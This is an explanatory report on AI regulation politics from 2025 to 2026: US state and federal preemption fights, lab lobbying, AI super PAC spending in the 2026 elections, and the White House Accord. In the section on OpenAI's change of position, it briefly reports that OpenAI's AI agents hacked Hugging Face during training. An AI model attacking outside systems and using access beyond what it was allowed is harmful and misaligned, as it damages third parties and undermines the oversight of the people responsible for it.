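In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, due to apply from August 2026, by up to 16 months in most cases. A trade group representing Google and Meta had asked for a pause. But dozens of European companies had too, and the technical standards were late, so it is hard to tell how much the American companies contributed. The proposal kept the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had begun in August 2025 and matter more for catastrophic risk.

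### The case against different state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to preempt state AI laws. The voluntary framework it proposed would have given companies a single "front door" to the federal government without setting any rules, according to Fortune (2025). Lehane argued that burdensome state laws would help China. At the time, 741 state AI bills were pending, some of them on the same subjects.

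Lehane (2026) has since developed OpenAI's argument in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He says that inconsistent laws are hard to enforce and take money away from safety work, especially at small companies. He also says that states lack access to the classified information needed to assess national-security risks.

The worry about fragmented state laws has some merit. A lab usually trains one model for the whole country, so a strict rule on training in one large state affects customers everywhere. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* also treats the worry as well founded, citing Colorado's broad law on high-risk AI and proposals in Virginia and Texas.

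The argument is weaker for safety laws on frontier models. Only California, New York and Illinois had passed such laws by mid-2026, and their disclosure rules were nearly identical. The laws also exempt small developers from the heaviest duties. Most of the 741 bills were about other subjects, so the total is a poor measure of the burden of safety regulation. Colorado has since replaced its law with a milder one, which suggests that states can correct their mistakes.

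### Preemption with and without a federal standard

Congress could preempt state AI laws in two very different ways. It could cancel them and put almost nothing in their place, or it could replace them with federal rules. Federal rules could make regulation stricter or looser, depending on what they require and which state laws they displace.

| Proposal | What it would do to state laws | Federal safety rules in return | Result |
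|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Block most AI-specific laws for up to ten years | Essentially none | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Similar preemption | None agreed | Republicans dropped it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Have agencies challenge them | None, but it called for a national standard | States kept passing laws |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Block laws on AI development for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits | Sponsors revised it in July |
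| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override them, with details unsettled | Duty of care and power to block models | Still under negotiation in September |

The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Amodei publicly opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove it from a budget bill.

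President Trump renewed the campaign that November, calling for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (WLF, 2026). Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes John Thune, the Senate majority leader, calling the measure "controversial". *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Check My Ads, attributes the defeat to a revolt by state legislators, attorneys general and the public.

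Trump's executive order followed in December. A president cannot cancel a state law this way, so the order relied on lawsuits and pressure over federal money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that imposed "undue burdens", but Biometric Update noted that the White House also wanted to preserve some state powers. Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

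### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the first serious offer of federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Trahan acted because of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April that was unusually good at finding ways to attack computer systems.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

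Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports state AI laws, said the draft would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. OpenAI called the draft a productive step. Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk and called for independent safety tests, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

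In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft the best federal proposal yet for frontier AI, because it would let a federal agency write detailed rules. Illinois, for example, requires audits, but companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. It could also require better disclosure from companies like xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, which Bullock says meets California's requirements with a document that gives little detail.

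Bullock still thinks the draft would do more harm than good, because it would displace so much state law. "Specifically regulating" is a new phrase in preemption law, and he expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. If a company could comply with a rule on children's chatbots only by training its model differently, a court might treat that rule as regulating development. He worries most that the draft would block laws states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when models will be more capable.

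Going without a statute also has drawbacks. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, another Anthropic model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argues that without a statute, officials will keep improvising in this way, using laws that Congress did not write for AI and giving the affected company little protection.

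In July the sponsors turned the draft's safety provisions into a narrower bill with less preemption, the FRONTIER Act. Its coverage depends on how much a company spends on AI research and development, according to Rep. Obernolte's office. Such spending is probably a better measure of danger than revenue, which the draft used for its threshold.

### The Senate draft and the state of Congress

In September 2026, Senate negotiators Thune, Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were discussing a bill that would go further. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

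That would be stricter than any of the state laws it replaced. Over about 15 months, preemption proposals went from offering almost nothing in return to offering a power to stop releases. Hashim argues in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that opponents of regulation threw away their best deal, because every new state law strengthened safety advocates' position in Washington. This is plausible, but the models had also changed. Mythos alarmed officials who had dismissed the risk, and they might have asked for stricter rules even if the industry had compromised in 2025.

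Congress has been slow to turn any of this into law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Neither chamber appears to have passed a frontier AI bill that would preempt state laws by early December. Lehane has said he expects a national law in early 2027, after the new Congress arrives.

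### "Reverse federalism"

OpenAI turned to the states because the 2025 moratorium failed. PYMNTS described OpenAI's letter to Newsom that August as a turnaround for a company that had long wanted the federal government to override the states.

Lehane now promotes "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws that Congress can later copy. The laws' common elements are published risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that OpenAI enlarged its state policy team in September 2026.

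Lehane told Politico that he modelled the plan on the industry's campaign for similar state privacy laws. Culpepper and Lee described the same campaign as a way to keep California's much stronger privacy law from spreading. Lehane says the AI version is different because OpenAI wants relatively strong rules, which would reassure a public that increasingly dislikes AI.

The comparison with privacy still suggests a risk in matching state laws. They can spread a good rule quickly, but they also make it harder for any one state to try a stricter one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that states had passed modest laws similar to existing industry practice, while the most demanding bills had failed.

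The strategy also seems to conflict with donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a super PAC that wants federal preemption. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, suggests that the positions are consistent if OpenAI wants to help write the rules, wherever that happens. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law supports this reading because it would build on the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

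### Illinois, Massachusetts and OpenAI's change of position

In April 2026, OpenAI backed Illinois bill SB 3444, which would have shielded AI developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill would have protected developers that published safety reports and did not cause the disaster deliberately or recklessly. OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while keeping AI available to people and businesses.

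Anthropic opposed the bill, and its state lobbyist, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Fortune, 2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter liability bills, told the magazine that the bill required very little in exchange for near-total protection. The bill was a clear attempt to weaken the law, since the threat of lawsuits is one of the few incentives to prevent harms that no regulator has thought of.

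A month later OpenAI endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which required annual outside audits and became law. Even Calvin was pleasantly surprised, because he had expected OpenAI to push for a version without audits.

Massachusetts then considered a stricter bill, which would require large developers to hire outside evaluators to test their models every four months, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). CCIA and SIIA (2026), two technology trade groups, opposed the bill. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Google and OpenAI also opposed it. Anthropic supported it as part of a strategy, described in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic pushes states to compete on ever-tougher AI safety rules* (2026), of encouraging each state to pass a stricter law than the last. In early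 September, negotiators from the two chambers had not yet decided whether to keep the testing requirement.

Anthropic also paid for a poll of 1,264 Massachusetts voters, which found broad support for state safety rules. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) discloses the sponsorship. The result may well be right, but people should treat a poll that a company commissions to promote a bill as advocacy, whichever side the company is on.

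OpenAI changed its position on California's law in August 2026, after its AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during training in July. Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a duty to disclose such attacks, and OpenAI asked for stronger rules 18 days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, presents the request as a break from the assumption that companies always prefer less regulation.

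Two or three days before that request, OpenAI wrote to Massachusetts legislators asking them to copy Illinois instead of requiring more frequent tests. It may simply have wanted California to set a somewhat higher standard that other states would match.

OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do and promised to support state bills until Congress acted. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* lists four bills that OpenAI supported in California, including standards for AI auditors and protections against AI-enabled biological threats. By then OpenAI was supporting more regulation than it had in 2025, though it would have struggled to argue that current law was enough after its own agents had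 hacked another company.

### The subpoenas

OpenAI's most aggressive tactic was to send subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. It did this in 2025 while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. Among other things, OpenAI sought his private messages about SB 53, California's AI safety bill. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case against OpenAI but said Musk did not fund the group. Tyler Johnston, who runs the small watchdog The Midas Project, said OpenAI had demanded a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and congressional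 offices.

Kwon answered that Encode had joined the dispute by filing its brief, and that it was reasonable for OpenAI to want to know who was funding the groups opposing it. He described subpoenas to outside parties as a normal part of litigation. His answer explains a question about Musk's money much better than a request for messages about a state safety bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

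The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. They may have made smaller groups more cautious, since even a weak legal demand can be expensive to answer. They also gave Calvin a much larger audience when he described his experience that October.

### People from Airbnb and Uber

Lehane worked in Bill Clinton's White House and was a spokesman for Al Gore's 2000 presidential campaign. He joined Airbnb in 2015 and led its policy work through the Proposition F campaign and the growth of its host clubs. He then moved to a cryptocurrency investment firm and advised on that industry's election spending. He joined OpenAI in 2024.

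His recent work concerns elections as much as legislation. In November 2026 he published a memo predicting that AI would be the top issue in the 2028 presidential election. He compared a future pledge to halt data-centre construction to the 2002 vote for the Iraq war. *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the memo also cites polling in which 66% of voters wanted AI development to continue, including 53% who wanted stronger safeguards. Those results suggest that OpenAI's new support for safety rules would help it politically as well as being good policy.

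Jill Hazelbaker, who had apologised on Uber's behalf after the Uber Files, agreed to join OpenAI in November 2026 as chief corporate affairs officer. She had spent 11 years at Uber and was its president when she left, according to *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026). She was due to start in early December and report to Brockman, so her work cannot explain anything OpenAI did before then. Her experience does not show which political approach she would bring, because she was at Uber for part of Travis Kalanick's time as chief executive and for the long effort to repair its reputation afterwards.

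### Have any labs mobilised their users?

There is no well-documented case of an AI lab using its chatbot to get customers to lobby legislators, though one might expect OpenAI to use Airbnb's tactics because Lehane worked at both companies. Accounts of the campaigns over state safety laws describe letters, meetings, polls, advertisements and election spending, but nothing like Uber's in-app petitions or Airbnb's host clubs. A smaller effort may have gone unreported.

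The labs may have had little reason to rally their users against safety laws. None of the main laws threatened to take ChatGPT or Claude away, so a company could not honestly warn users that they were about to lose access. The labs also did well in private meetings with governors' staff, and a flood of messages from users might have drawn attention to the risks of their products, as may have happened to Uber.

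Chatbot users can be persuaded to complain about losing a product, but they are much less likely to organise against an audit requirement. When OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained to the company that it brought the model back for paying customers within days.

### How companies influence officials

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied the less visible kinds of influence by interviewing 17 experts on American AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily.

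The researchers then counted how many of the interviews mentioned each channel of influence:

- agenda-setting, or deciding which problems officials discuss (15)
- advocacy, including lobbying (13)
- influence over academic research (10)
- controlling the information officials receive (9)
- the status that companies and their staff enjoy among officials (7)
- influence over the media (7)

These numbers reflect what a small group of experts noticed and don't measure how well each channel worked. The interviews also predate SB 53, the RAISE Act and the largest AI super PACs. Still, OpenAI's federal blueprint is a good example of agenda-setting because it gave legislators a detailed proposal when they were looking for one.

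*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments sent to federal agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. Businesses provided less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and legal sources. This is some evidence against the idea that companies use their expertise to overwhelm officials, since one might expect companies doing that to cite the most technical evidence.

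The study measured what people cited, not whether officials changed their minds. It also covered only written comments to federal agencies, and private conversations with governors leave far fewer records for researchers to count.

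## What happened when AI money entered the 2026 US elections?

Two rival networks of super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 US elections. Leading the Future wanted light national rules for AI, and most of its money came from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and the president of OpenAI. Public First wanted stricter rules and had Anthropic's support. The candidate Leading the Future fought hardest lost his primary, but the winner also wanted to regulate AI. Leading the Future also backed the losing Republicans in three close November races. Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, which explains most of the results at least as well as anger about AI does. The best evidence of a backlash comes from local votes on data centres, where the industry lost 40 out of 41.

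### The two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to support friendly Democrats and Republicans and oppose politicians it thought were holding the industry back. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The network's main goal was a single national framework that would preempt state AI laws.

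It had one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. It also had an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks the industry's political money, points out that the non-profit does not have to name its donors.

Public First launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future, and also had an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit, Public First Action, in February 2026, and had given $40 million by November. Dario Amodei gave another $1 million himself.

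Two smaller groups joined the pro-regulation side later. Guardrails Alliance drew on AI workers and teachers' unions, and a former Kamala Harris campaign aide helped lead Tomorrow Together. Both groups wanted AI money to embarrass any candidate who benefited from it.

### A method from the cryptocurrency industry

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC network that cryptocurrency companies used in the 2024 elections. That industry spent $130 million that year (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the network collects a huge sum, uses it to punish a few candidates who want strict rules, and gives money to allies and possible allies in both parties. Other politicians see what happened and become more careful.

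Fairshake's targets in 2024 included Ohio senator Sherrod Brown, who lost. Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said afterwards that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

Chris Lehane, a strategist who had worked on crypto's election spending with Fairshake, helped found Leading the Future, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

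*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) says that advertisements from both American Mission's network and Public First's largely avoided AI. In Texas, for example, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it mentioned technology investment and China but not AI.

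A Fairshake-style network takes almost the opposite approach to Uber's in-app petitions. Uber wanted voters to think about ride-hailing because they liked the service. The network avoids raising its issue with voters, who may disagree with the donors, but makes sure legislators know who paid.

These networks also give small sums to candidates who are nearly certain to win. That may earn some loyalty, and it makes the networks' win rates look impressive. An overall win rate is therefore very weak evidence of whether the money changed anything.

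### New York's 12th District

The largest fight was over a Manhattan seat in Congress. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which made him an obvious target. In the Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Counting Public First's allies, support for Bores came to $19 million and spending by both sides to about $27 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

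Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". By October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Neither network got much for its money. Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop one supporter of AI regulation, but Manhattan voters nominated another, Lasher. Public First's side spent more than twice as much and still lost. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, so the result doesn't show that Leading the Future's attacks worked.

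Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and used to work for Google, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. If so, the signal was mixed, because a legislator who writes an AI safety bill might now expect both millions of dollars in attack advertisements and millions in support. Fairshake's targets in 2024 had no such rival network to help them.

After losing, Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A losing candidate has reason to say that, but Leading the Future did not celebrate his defeat either. Encode's Nathan Calvin thought this was because the network knew it had not caused the loss, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

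Attacking AI money could also help Republicans politically. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, had ignored White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs during his state Senate campaign and won his race the same week.

### The revolt at OpenAI

Brockman said he had donated to Leading the Future in a personal capacity. Some OpenAI employees saw the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In June OpenAI wrote in a blog post that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

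Ten days later, Brockman told staff in an internal message that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become and had no plans to give it more money. Leading the Future had expected a second $25 million from him and his wife that year. The public learned of his decision only on 30 September, when the New York Times reported it (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

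Some employees went further and supported the other side. In July, a group said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance. Lovely (2026) used internal messages to report on the dispute in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*.

Other donors also lost interest. A spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving, and Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may have meant that it was failing to win elections, hurting the industry's reputation, or both.

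Staff were a stronger check on OpenAI than they seem to have been on Uber or Airbnb. AI labs compete for a small number of researchers who can easily find work elsewhere, many of whom worry about AI's risks. Brockman changed his mind months before the November elections, so his network's losses that month cannot have been the reason.

### How much did AI groups spend?

Published totals differ mainly because they count different things:

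- **$72.3 million** is the figure Gage takes from the news site Transformer's tracker, as of 6 November. It covers independent expenditures, meaning money that groups spend for or against candidates without coordinating with a campaign. Only super PACs focused on AI count towards it.
- **$79 million** is White's total for AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats.
- **$112 million** appears on White's tracker, in White's *Election results*, but it combines AI with cryptocurrency and covers only the general election.
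- **$250 million** also combines the two industries but includes the primaries. Cryptocurrency accounts for about $170 million of it.
- **Over $180 million** is what AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and non-profits, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The groups had not spent all of it on candidates.

The first two are the best estimates of AI spending on federal candidates. They may still change, because the committees' post-election reports were due on 3 December. They exclude state elections, for which Meta set up its own super PACs.

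AI money funded both sides, and more of it went to groups that wanted more regulation. By Transformer's figures, those groups spent $44.4 million and Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million. This differs from the usual picture, in which an industry outspends its critics.

Leading the Future spent much more in total than it spent on candidates. Its committees had raised about $75 million and had just over $20 million left, so they must have spent around $55 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that The Intercept found the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A campaign-finance watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

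Even so, the two networks together spent far less than the roughly $200 million behind California's Proposition 22. That money went directly into changing one law, whereas a super PAC has to help elect legislators and then hope they vote its way.

### The November results

The two networks became more cautious after New York. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of Leading the Future's general-election money went to safe seats. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

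Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" in advertisements and portrayed her as caring more about President Trump's data centre than the cost of living. Andrews won. Estimates of the AI money behind Graham range from $3.2 million in one tracker of federal filings to $4.8 million in press reports.

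Gage names the candidates in the table below. It leaves out most of the safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) won | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) lost |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) and Scott Wiener (California) won | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) won; Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (both Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama) and Scott Singer (Florida) lost |

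Leading the Future won one of its four races in the table, and Public First won five of nine. A third group, Alliance for a Better Future, favoured the industry and backed Republicans. It spent money on Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

Some of the winners will matter more for AI policy than the win rates. Wiener wrote California's main AI safety bills. Rutinel sponsored what Curi calls the country's first comprehensive AI bill. Abdul El-Sayed, whom Guardrails Alliance supported, won Michigan's Senate race after calling for a ban on superintelligent AI and a new cabinet-level regulator.

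Fairshake's method worked badly in 2026. Sherrod Brown ran for the Senate again in Ohio and won, although crypto groups spent more than $64 million opposing him. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million from crypto and AI on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of that gap is due to crypto's spending in Ohio, so the totals are a poor guide to how AI money did.

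### The votes on data centres

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. They approved 27 that restricted or opposed construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centres and other developments.

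These votes are better evidence of public anger than the races for Congress, because people were voting on the industry directly. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a Newsweek event that Democratic and Republican areas had voted similarly, so the Democrats' good year doesn't explain the results. But the 41 places were not a random sample of the country, because measures like these tend to reach the ballot where residents are already upset about a project.

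People often objected to data centres for practical reasons, such as electricity bills, water and the local environment. Focus group participants described them as "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Persily thought wider fears about AI also shaped how people saw the buildings.

None of these measures would require a company to test its models or report accidents. A ban in one town probably just moves the data centre to another, though enough bans could slow AI development by limiting computing power. If opposition to AI keeps taking this form, it may produce strict rules for data centres that don't affect what the models running in them can do.

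### Did voters care about AI?

Two polls seem to conflict on how much AI mattered to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that only 1% named AI as the issue that drove their vote, which made it "literally the bottom option".

Both could be right, because a voter can call several things major factors but has to choose among them when a pollster asks what mattered most. Someone who voted mainly because of prices might have been thinking partly of an electricity bill that a data centre had pushed up. In an earlier survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

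The polls mostly agree that people are wary of AI. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they opposed an AI data centre in their area. In September, more than 75% told CNN they had fears and concerns about the growth of AI (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). When Buchanan asked respondents which industries Democrats should crack down on, they placed AI companies alongside drug companies and health insurers.

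So AI was unpopular, but it wasn't most people's first concern. This was a problem for a network using Fairshake's method, because although few voters were thinking about AI policy on their own, an opponent who knew that a candidate had received AI money could easily make it an issue.

### Was it a backlash?

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) supports this, reporting that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were "AI boosters" according to its own ratings of members of Congress.

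That count doesn't prove much by itself. Republicans were more favourable to data centres than Democrats were, so in a bad year for Republicans many of the losers would likely be boosters anyway. To show that AI hurt them, Newsweek would also need to show that a smaller share of the surviving Republicans were boosters. Newsweek also counted early, and Democrats eventually flipped more than 40 House seats.

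A candidate's party predicts the results in the table much better than their position on AI does. Excluding Wiener, whose San Francisco seat was never likely to go to a Republican, all four Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Leading the Future did badly in close races largely because it had backed Republicans in most of them, and Public First's Republicans did almost as badly.

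Republican spending failed nearly everywhere that autumn. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, which uses federal filings, shows that only 3% of general-election spending by the main Senate Republican super PAC, and 4% by its House counterpart, went towards winning candidates. We can therefore learn little about AI from three Republican losses. The South Carolina result also looks less surprising because Democrats won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas too, where AI groups spent little or nothing.

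The same problem affects the pro-regulation groups' claims of success. Gage reports that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together went 11 for 11 against the candidates they targeted. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, Brown's opponent in Ohio, so the 11 results cover only ten people, nine of them Republicans. The defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, is harder to attribute to a good year for Democrats, but it is only one race.

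Comparing Republicans who received AI money with similar Republicans who did not would be more useful than counting wins, because it would show whether voters swung further against the first group. But it would still miss part of the effect if anger about data centres hurt every Republican, including those the AI groups ignored.

The evidence of a backlash is stronger among political professionals than among voters. Leading the Future's spending led rivals to organise against it, and they recruited some of OpenAI's own staff. At least two major donors backed away. The network mostly stayed out of competitive races and avoided talking about AI in its advertisements, which suggests that it knew AI was unpopular.

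Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is planning for 2028. Legislators who saw what happened to Bores may also be more careful about AI bills, and election results would not show this.

### Does Anthropic's spending serve Anthropic?

Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, puts Anthropic in the same category as OpenAI's backers. It describes a very small group of companies, executives and investors paying to elect candidates who will support the policies they prefer. On this view, Anthropic's preference for stricter rules makes little difference, because the company is still using its money to shape laws in which it has a large stake.

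Kovacevich blames Anthropic for starting the contest. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws. But much of the industry was fighting SB 1047 before Anthropic gave it even cautious support.

Anthropic said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy, and that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing regulation (WYSU, 2026). It has barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's gifts on elections. That condition has some effect, but less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for the non-profit's policy work, the non-profit can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

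Anthropic's reply also doesn't address self-interest. The company presents itself as the careful AI lab, and a law that requires what it already does would cost it less than it would cost a rival. But the state laws Anthropic supports would bind Anthropic too, and a company that cared only about its costs would find it cheaper to oppose them.

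## What do AI labs gain and risk by asking to be regulated?

An AI lab that asks for regulation may earn goodwill, help write the rules and get some assurance that rivals won't gain by skimping on safety. It also risks getting stricter rules than it wanted, and looking dishonest if it then fights the bills that follow. The main American safety laws spare small developers the heaviest duties, so they don't fit well with the frequent criticism that large labs want rules their small competitors can't afford. The worry that companies' promises and research will replace binding law is better founded. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, and OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the shared limits on AI it proposed in November.

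### Four things labs say about regulation

In public, the labs have taken four different positions:

- They call for binding rules. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and suggested an international body that could inspect them.
- They offer voluntary commitments, as in the White House Accord of 29 September 2026.
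- They warn that rules would hand the lead to China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes a submission from March 2025 in which OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".
- They present safety work as a reason for lighter law. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote of California's SB 1047 that the science of testing AI was very new, which was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, collect several statements like this.

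OpenAI has taken all four positions at one time or another, and they don't always conflict. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI also asked governments not to apply similar standards to technology "far below this bar", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. In practice, it was asking for strict oversight of systems nobody had built yet and lighter treatment of the ones it was selling. Sam Altman made his short-lived threat to leave the EU in the same month.

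### The White House Accord

The companies that signed the accord with President Trump were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's lab xAI. They promised technical safety controls, internal monitoring of their models, outside audits and oversight by their boards. The accord gave no dates for any of this. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December:

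- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These demands are modest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had written safety frameworks and staff who tested their models. Each company hires its own auditor, who has no deadline. Because the pledges are voluntary, the government task force that agreed on the dates can't penalize a company that misses them. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has fought several state safety bills.

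In return, the companies got terms that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Senators were discussing a power to block unsafe models that same month, and a friendly agreement with the White House may have given some of them a reason to wait.

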